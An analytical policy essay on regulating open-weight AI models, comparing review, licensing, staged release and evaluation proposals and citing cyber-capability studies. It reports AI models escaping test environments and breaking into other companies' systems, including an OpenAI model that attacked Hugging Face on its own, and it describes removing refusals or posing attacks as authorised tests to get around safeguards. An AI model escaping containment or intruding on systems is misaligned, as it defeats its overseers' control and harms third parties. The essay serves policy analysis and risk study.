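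MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should make testing less rigorous than it was for 1.1. His reasoning is sound, since a model that breaks out of its test environment is dangerous whether or not strangers can download it. The open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it didn't intrude on anyone else's systems.

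Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy himself describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though this does not show that its instructions would work. MacCarthy responds that people can also strip safety features from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is his weakest argument, because a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. Casper and colleagues offer a better answer by proposing that evaluators tamper with a model before measuring it.

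MacCarthy argues that the government must ban any model that fails review, because a review without consequences would be ineffective. He thinks it could partly enforce a ban because people usually download weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or run models on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Some people would still find copies, just as some obtain illegal guns, but ordinary companies and users would avoid the banned models.

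Such a ban would work best on a model that an American developer has not yet published, because the weights would stay private unless someone stole or leaked them. If a foreign developer has already published a model, a ban only makes copies harder to find, and it mainly deters the law-abiding businesses that Amodei considers unlikely attackers. Cloud companies can refuse to run a model that needs specialised hardware, but Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. MacCarthy accepts that American law is hard to enforce against companies and customers abroad. He hopes for an agreement with China, and would give it a reason to cooperate by allowing only models that comply with American safety rules into the American market.

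### Restricting who may build

MacCarthy would let anyone build a model and would judge the result. A stricter view is that some technologies are too dangerous to let everyone build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for this view in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), with biotechnology as a leading example.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Police could not watch everybody, and punishment would not deter people willing to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than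 one in a million, or over 8,000 worldwide. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Partial measures against such a technology do surprisingly little. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation, and each tenfold range from 1 to 100,000 is equally likely to contain that number. Halving the number of willing attackers moves it less than a third of the way down one of those five ranges, so the risk falls by only about 6%. Bostrom estimates 5% or 10%. For smaller attacks, where the harm from each adds to the total, half as many attackers would mean roughly half as much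 harm.

Bostrom's partial remedies for biology include licences to discourage amateur biohacking, background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy the machines. Selling access to an AI model while keeping its weights private resembles the last of these. A general remedy would require surveillance of everyone, which he illustrates with a neck-worn tag carrying cameras and microphones. But he treats the hypothesis as an open question and deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such policing, one of which is the concentration of power that Howard fears. To apply the argument to open models, one would also have to show that a model could make mass destruction nearly as easy as the hypothesis supposes.

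Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described what AI licences might look like. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval in that the developer would have to show that a finished model met safety standards before releasing it widely. They also considered a development licence, because people can steal a model before release and companies use models internally before selling them. A developer might have to protect its weights against theft and assess the risks before starting a new training run. Their precedents include American rules that require most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

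They thought licences were warranted only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies for smaller ones. Licensing had influential support at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Senate testimony in favour of it from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND.

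Hendrycks and colleagues also want strict controls, but they doubt that traditional licensing suits AI developers. They argue that the best safeguards can change every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They prefer mandatory government tests of safeguards, together with a legal presumption that developers are partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause great harm. They would license sellers of advanced AI chips, who would have to declare where each chip goes. They also suggest chips that block training without explicit authorisation, which would amount to a licence for training runs. And they want countries to agree never to publish the weights of models equivalent to expert virologists, a rule that would apply to hobbyists as well as laboratories.

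### What each kind of permission would mean for a freelancer

A builder's licence belongs to a person or company, so one licence could cover everything its holder makes, and a freelancer with fifty derivatives would not need fifty approvals. But the licensing authority would have to know who the holder was, and many freelancers work under pseudonyms. The licence would also reveal little about any particular model, since even a careful holder can merge a stranger's weights into one.

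Training runs would normally need a licence only above some amount of computation, which most freelancers would never come near. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with 27 billion weights on five million tokens (words or parts of words) of detective fiction would use about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. That is less than one ten-millionth of Anthropic's threshold. Merging models and editing weights directly involve no training, so someone who removed a model's refusals that way would not need a licence either. Licensing would affect freelancers mainly when a regulator refused a large run, because they would have one fewer model to build on.

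How much a review of finished models would affect freelancers depends on whom it covers. Anthropic's June framework would exempt someone who fine-tunes Kimi K3 at home, because that person's AI income and spending would be far below its thresholds. Amodei's July wording has no financial condition, so read literally it would cover that person's model too. Reviewers could avoid many repeat tests by testing the original model with its safeguards removed, but they would still miss dangerous capabilities that a derivative's maker had added.

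## Proposals to combine open release with review

Some proposals would keep open release but make it depend on what tests find. They differ mainly in who decides. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, would leave the decision to the developer. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that public safety institutes set the limits. A group at RAND concentrates on whether the tests suit a model that anyone can alter. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market American think tank, would require large laboratories to publish weights in return for a legal privilege.

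None of these plans has a federal reviewer. The White House told American AI companies in August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times.

### Staged release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that a developer first let a small group of trusted security teams use a new model on the developer's own servers. These teams would find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations before the public.

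Another stage is hosted fine-tuning. The customer chooses the data and the training method, and the company trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights on its servers. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so a customer can do more harm this way than by only asking questions, but the company can still monitor the customer's activity and close the account. Such access is also useful to defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines itself runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

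Vetted safety researchers would get deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. The company argues that people know how easily a model's refusals can be removed only because researchers could study open weights. The general public would then get monitored access, so the developer could look for patterns of misuse before giving up control. The developer would publish the weights last, if at all.

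The developer decides when to move on. It should choose the most open option the evidence supports, and stop if the model looks too dangerous or society's defences are not ready. A model held back this year might be safe to publish next year, because defenders may have caught up. For its own Inkling models, the company relied on internal tests, outside testers and versions it had trained not to refuse.

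Thinking Machines plans to publish a fuller framework, but says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, which changes should pause a release, or how to measure whether defences are ready. Without those criteria, outsiders cannot show that a developer moved too soon. Two developers with the same test results could cite the same rule, and one could publish while the other waited.

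It is also unclear how much developers would learn from the monitored stages. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a stage would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people would actually misuse the model. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But if they know that the weights will be released in a few months, they also have little reason to use the monitored service, so monitoring would catch only those who are careless or impatient.

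Engineers have looked for release stages closer to full release. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. This is slow because the two have to exchange data for each piece of text the model produces. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small. With homomorphic encryption, a developer could instead publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. Qwen3.8-27B has hundreds of times as many.

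Few developers report staging their releases. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight model families: the ten most downloaded text or multimodal families of 2025 and six image or video generators. They found no mention of staged deployment. Some developers may have staged a release without documenting it, but then others cannot learn from what those developers found.

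### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* begins with the complaint that developers alone now decide what to release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, give the example of gpt-oss. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed this model for more testing, trained versions of it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models may have been just as safe, but the public had to rely on the developers' judgment.

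Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and publish the methods for testing against them. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help the institutes describe realistic threats. Security agencies could contribute classified knowledge, which the institutes would turn into guidance that other countries can use without learning the secrets.

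A developer would then have to assess its model against these standards before release. The assessment could take the form of a safety case, a format that the UK's AI Security Institute has been developing. A safety case combines a precise claim about safety, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives a biology graduate no more help in making a pathogen than a textbook does. It would support this with a trial comparing graduates who used the model with graduates who used a textbook, and it would have to explain why the result still holds once someone has removed the model's refusals.

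The result would determine how openly the developer may release the model. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as they now apply for genetic and health records from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, where they can use the model without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

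The institutes would set the standard, and a developer that could not show its model was safe would have to restrict it. Tests can rarely prove that a dangerous ability is absent. An institute that demanded strong proof would therefore hold back many harmless models, while one that accepted weak proof would again be trusting developers. The scheme would also be voluntary until governments wrote it into law. The authors think formal international standards would take too long, and they want national institutes to cooperate in the meantime. But those institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for instance, focuses more on particular applications than on the most advanced models. If one country sets a looser threshold than the rest, people everywhere can download the models it allows.

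The verified-download tier restricts access only until one approved researcher leaks the weights, as happened within a week when Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023. A sandbox largely avoids this problem, but researchers can do only what its operator permits, and they lose access if the operator shuts it down.

### Proportional evaluation

Both schemes depend on good tests, but the usual tests were designed for models that stay under their developers' control. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests do not account for risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches to evaluation. They also reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one family fulfilled all four approaches and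 most fulfilled none.

The survey by Casper and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they are not wholly independent. Of the 16 families in the earlier survey, only gpt-oss came with results from tests in which people tampered with the model to see what others could do to it after release. Reports of precautions during training were much more common. Six of the ten text and multimodal families had at least a brief note on keeping unsafe material out of the training data.

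One reason may be the amount of testing required. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmful purpose can vary the data, the training method, the length of training and the size of each adjustment. Researchers do not yet know which combinations a tester must try. A tester who tried every combination of four datasets, three lengths of training and three sizes of adjustment would need 36 training runs before measuring any results.

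Regulators need a way to decide how much testing they can fairly demand. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) addresses this legal question. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, describes a three-step method for weighing an evaluation against the burden it imposes, including computing power, staff effort and disruption to a release.

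Under an evaluation standard alone, a developer could test a model thoroughly, find that it is dangerous and publish it anyway. Someone else has to attach a consequence to the result, such as a government that forbids release, a hub that refuses to host the model or a customer that refuses to buy it. A standard can still make it harder to satisfy the other proposals with a token test.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

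The Manhattan Institute's plan would use an incentive. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI laboratories say it discourages them from working together on security. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. The laboratories want Congress to create a safe harbour, which would shield companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

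*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that Congress create a voluntary safe harbour for AI laboratories. A laboratory that claimed it could cooperate with rivals on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of its models. In return, it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. If a model failed, its weights would stay private.

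The proposal is mainly concerned with competition with China. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions to their models. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. American laboratories publish models irregularly, so businesses cannot plan around the next release. Regular releases would let many hosting companies offer the same American model and compete on price, as they already do with Chinese ones.

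They also make a security argument. The government testing centre CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for American comparison models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked by an attacker as agents built on two leading American models.

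These two results should carry different weight. Resistance to hijacking protects a model's honest users, who have every reason to keep it, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals that protect third parties. Replacing Chinese open models with American ones could therefore make businesses safer while doing little to stop a determined criminal.

The proposal acknowledges that its conditions are hard to meet together. A published model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to pass its evaluation, and not so revealing that it gives away a laboratory's valuable methods. Making a model stronger helps with the first condition but tends to make the other two harder to meet. Many laboratories would rather keep their models private, so they might not try very hard to meet all three. If failing the evaluation excused a laboratory from publishing and let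 it keep its antitrust protection, it would have a reason to fail. The scheme works only if a laboratory that keeps failing loses that protection.

Small companies may not be able to afford it either. Just Security notes that the legal uncertainty may be even more daunting for startups, which have less money for lawyers. But a startup that needs to share information about an attack may have no capable model to publish on a schedule.

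### Two people and a fine-tune

Suppose two programmers rent servers for a month and fine-tune Kimi K3 on thousands of software flaws and their fixes. They want to give small firms a free tool for checking their code. Their model finds flaws that the original misses, but an attacker could use it just as easily as the code's owner. They plan to upload the model to a hub under a pseudonym.

The stages in Thinking Machines' plan are designed for a company with servers, customer accounts and staff to monitor them. The two programmers have none of these. They could imitate the early stages with few resources by sharing the model privately with the maintainers of some widely used programs, waiting six weeks and then publishing it, but the plan does not specify who would ask them to do this. If Kimi K3 had still been at the hosted stage, they could have built their tool but not published it, and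 the host could have watched them build it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly notes that a provider can detect and reverse harmful fine-tuning on its own servers, but that once the weights are public, derivatives go into use with no mechanism for evaluating them first.

Özcan and colleagues list open-source communities, alongside developers and investors, among the "builders and enablers" of AI, and want them to support research on safeguards. But the tiers apply to models, and Özcan and colleagues do not specify whether a derivative inherits its parent's tier. If it does, nobody assesses what the programmers added to Kimi K3; otherwise, someone must evaluate their tool and every other derivative. And if Kimi K3 had been in the verified-download tier, two people without the backing of a university or employer would have struggled to show credentials.

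If proportional evaluation were required, the fine-tune's developers could not pay for 36 training runs and specialists to interpret the results. A regulator might excuse them because the burden is out of proportion to their means, but the danger of their model does not depend on how much money they have. Giving Kimi K3 and the fine-tune the same cybersecurity test and comparing the scores would be cheaper, but it would measure only the skill they meant to add and miss any change they did not intend. The 37-family review gives little guidance here because it covers families of models, not what each later modifier did.

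The exchange of antitrust protection for evaluation would not apply to programmers who build on the released models. They claim no protection, so they would not have to submit their work for evaluation. They would probably still benefit from the exchange, since it would give them a regular supply of American models. An evaluator would have examined each of those models, but not what the programmers made from it.

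### Delay, discretion and the final step

Supporters of open release object that every stage before publication also delays defenders. Hugging Face needed a model it could use at once when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. A list of vetted defenders helps only those already on it. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July open letter add that closed models are not inherently safe because attackers can breach them. Someone who stole a model during its monitored stage would have it before most potential victims did.

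Early access also tends to go to large organisations. In the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, the economic policy fellow Dario Marino warns that the firms most at risk of cyberattack systematically underinvest in defence. Such firms are unlikely to apply to a vetting programme. They can still benefit if the makers of their software get early access and fix it, provided the firms install the fixes.

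Thinking Machines accepts that the stages must move fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. Four stages of six weeks each would take about five and a half months. Closed models lead open ones in cyber capabilities by about that long, so a rival may have published something equally capable by the end. Staging can therefore give defenders roughly that much extra time at most if the model is at the frontier, and almost none if it is already no better than its open rivals.

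People who favour review object to leaving the developer in charge. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that safety should not depend on which chief executive happens to be making the decision. Her example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which many people regarded as responsible. The objection also applies to companies that stage their releases. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling but kept the final decision for itself.

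Moving the decision elsewhere is difficult. Hatheway also distrusts a federal review run by intelligence officials and shaped by the industry, and she wants the kind of independent verification that drug regulators require. Yet she reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The tiered scheme and the antitrust trade both need independent evaluators, who would have to come from the minority who work elsewhere or from the industry they are supposed to check. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks and other critics again complain that review entrenches the largest companies. This complaint applies least to the antitrust trade, because its obligations fall only on laboratories that ask for the privilege.

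None of these proposals makes publication reversible. Even *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access, treats evaluation and staged deployment only as an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms. Adding stages can make a mistaken release less likely, provided each stage catches dangerous models that the others missed. If each of three stages caught half of the dangerous models that reached it, one in eight would get through. But a model that becomes dangerous only when users connect it to a tool invented a year later would pass all three, and by then its developer could no longer withdraw it.

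## How much danger a new open model adds

All the proposals for review assume that some open models would noticeably increase danger. If a new model offers only what people can already get elsewhere, reviewers have little to find, and holding it back makes its users worse off for almost no benefit.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models add to the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If a model gives out facts about a virus that are also on Wikipedia, those facts add nothing to the risk. Their method has six steps, which they apply to attackers who use AI to search for flaws in software:

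1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers have long used automatic tools to find flaws.
3. Establish what defences exist. Software makers can run the same tools themselves, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this search with an open model.
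5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once the result is online, people with no technical skill can use it on a laptop or phone. Much of this danger comes from derivatives, which freelance creators can make, rather than from the original model. The researchers thought that it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, but that cracking down on models tailored for this purpose was feasible and justified.

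An open model adds more risk relative to a closed model whose safeguards work than relative to one that people can easily trick. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They conclude that those studies had not demonstrated an increase in risk, not that the dangers are imaginary. Their method does not determine whether to publish a model, because it does not weigh the benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

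### The test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want, to make gpt-oss comply with harmful requests. This brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability.

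They then trained it in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find mistakes another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

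In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other tests. On other tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the attacks on simulated networks.

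Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, but one weakness in the study's design made gpt-oss look more dangerous. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they compared a version of gpt-oss trained for harm with rivals that had no such training. Other weaknesses made gpt-oss look less dangerous. The researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and a real attacker might do better with more data and better tools. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, so they could not show whether a person with the model would succeed in a laboratory.

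This kind of test could spare freelancers many reviews. If a team with millions of dollars and OpenAI's training methods cannot make a model dangerous, a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on detective fiction is very unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

### The test of Inkling

Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for Inkling and Inkling-Small, its open-weight models from July 2026. Its own staff first tested what the models knew about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge. The staff also tried a broad range of other harmful requests, and paired harmful prompts with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and with text, images and audio.

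Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage its work or behave differently when it recognised a test. None found an ability that would meaningfully add to the risk already posed by existing open-weight models.

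Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions still performed comparably to existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues had gone further by also training gpt-oss in the dangerous skills. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, but its summary gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was.

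The company accepted that matching existing models on dangerous abilities was not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Low cost can also make them easier to use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports tests in which a full-length attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could afford about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

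### Many small increases

Comparing each new model only with the best one already public can let the total danger grow without limit. Suppose reviewers use a test of 100 dangerous tasks, and the best public model completes 20 of them. They allow any new model that completes at most five more. Ten developers then publish in turn, and each model completes four more tasks than the last. All ten pass, and the public can now download a model that completes 60. If models become seriously dangerous at 50 tasks, the eighth release crosses that line with 52, but reviewers allow it because it adds only four tasks, as each of the previous seven did.

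A single careless release makes this worse. If one developer skips the review and publishes a model that completes 60 tasks, 60 becomes the new baseline, and reviewers must then pass other developers' models that complete up to 65.

Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own method and advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well. In the example, reviewers with a fixed limit of 50 tasks would stop the eighth model. But if someone has already published a model that completes 60, the reviewers would also stop a harmless newcomer's model that completes 55, even though anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download the stronger one.

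The usual reply to calls for holding a model back is that equally capable models are already available. Thinking Machines made this argument about Inkling, saying that models at least as strong in dangerous fields could already be downloaded and that defenders already had to deal with them. The argument is good when an equally capable model is available at a similar price and runs on similar hardware. The developer of the strongest open model can't use it, because that model has no equal. The argument is also weaker when the comparable model is only expected. If two companies each publish because the other is about to, neither has shown that waiting would be useless, since an agreement between them could have delayed both releases.

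A developer controls only its own release, so it can reasonably ask how much danger that release adds. A government that sets rules for many developers can influence the whole series of releases, so it should also ask how the danger is likely to change over successive releases.

### How far behind the open models are

The cyber ability of open models has recently varied a lot from one release to the next. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the networks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. CAISI, the American testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability equal to that of a closed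 model from February.

Kimi K3 followed in July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American closed models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. No defenders were watching the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations.

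In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

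Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models vary with the tests. CAISI puts it about four months behind the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind on its own index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The most detailed evidence that a particular open release added danger comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

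One benchmark tests whether models can exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks, which required seizing control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both open-weight, scored zero. GLM-5.3 completed only four of the harder tasks, but no earlier open model in the comparison could do any of those four.

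The researchers also used the model as an attacker might. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. In another session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. It combined them into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time.

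Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request, but it cooperated 64% of the time when the researchers described the attack as an authorised security test. After they removed its refusals, it cooperated every time. The same tricks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Other developers published versions of GLM-5.3 without the refusals within days of its release. Attackers who use these versions don't have to remove the refusals themselves, but the ability to build exploits comes from the original model.

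CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and Anthropic's later results broadly match that assessment. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones, but CAISI has no product to sell. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 realistic, multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the company Irregular. That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

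Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. When it planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, GLM-5.3 drew on its memory of the code in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change, but this does not help it with a program it has never seen. Memory is less likely to explain the results on browser flaws in Anthropic's study, because nobody had planted those flaws and there was no corrected version to remember.

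GLM-5.3 added a real ability compared with earlier open models, but it is less clear whether it has added much harm. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as observing that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it on private machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the full model's size as 320 billion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits each, these would take up 160 gigabytes, far too much for most home computers, so casual criminals may be slow to adopt the model.

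### The breach at Hugging Face

The case most often cited to show that open models help defenders is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. No human directed the attack, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the model got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's upload-processing software, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend.

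Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that the intruder altered public models. At first the company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI provided that information on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

Hugging Face's security team first tried leading closed models, but analysing the attack meant submitting the attacker's commands and malicious code. The Stack reports that the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. SC Media quotes the team's advice that other defenders have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

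The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but much weaker evidence for releasing each new one. GLM-5.2 was already public and several months behind the best closed models, yet it was good enough to analyse the logs. Hugging Face could have carried out the same investigation if Moonshot and Z.ai had never published Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Anyone who judges a new model by how much danger it adds should judge its benefits the same way.

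The attacker in this case was a company's closed model, so the case does not show that open models are the main threat. Keeping weights private does not prevent harm if the company loses control of the model during its own tests.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed companies controlling them. Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. An open release also reaches defenders who would not have been selected, but attackers get the model on the same day. That undermines the low estimate of the added danger that Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024, which assumed that defenders would have better access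 to the best tools.

Whether a new open model helps defenders or attackers more depends partly on the kind of flaw. When a defender finds an unknown flaw first, the software's maker can fix it for everyone, and a stronger model speeds this up. When a flaw is already public, the maker may have released a fix, but users remain exposed until they install it. The experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash suggests that an attacker could exploit such a flaw within a working day for about $20. This is a much greater danger to a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year than to a company that updates its browsers overnight.

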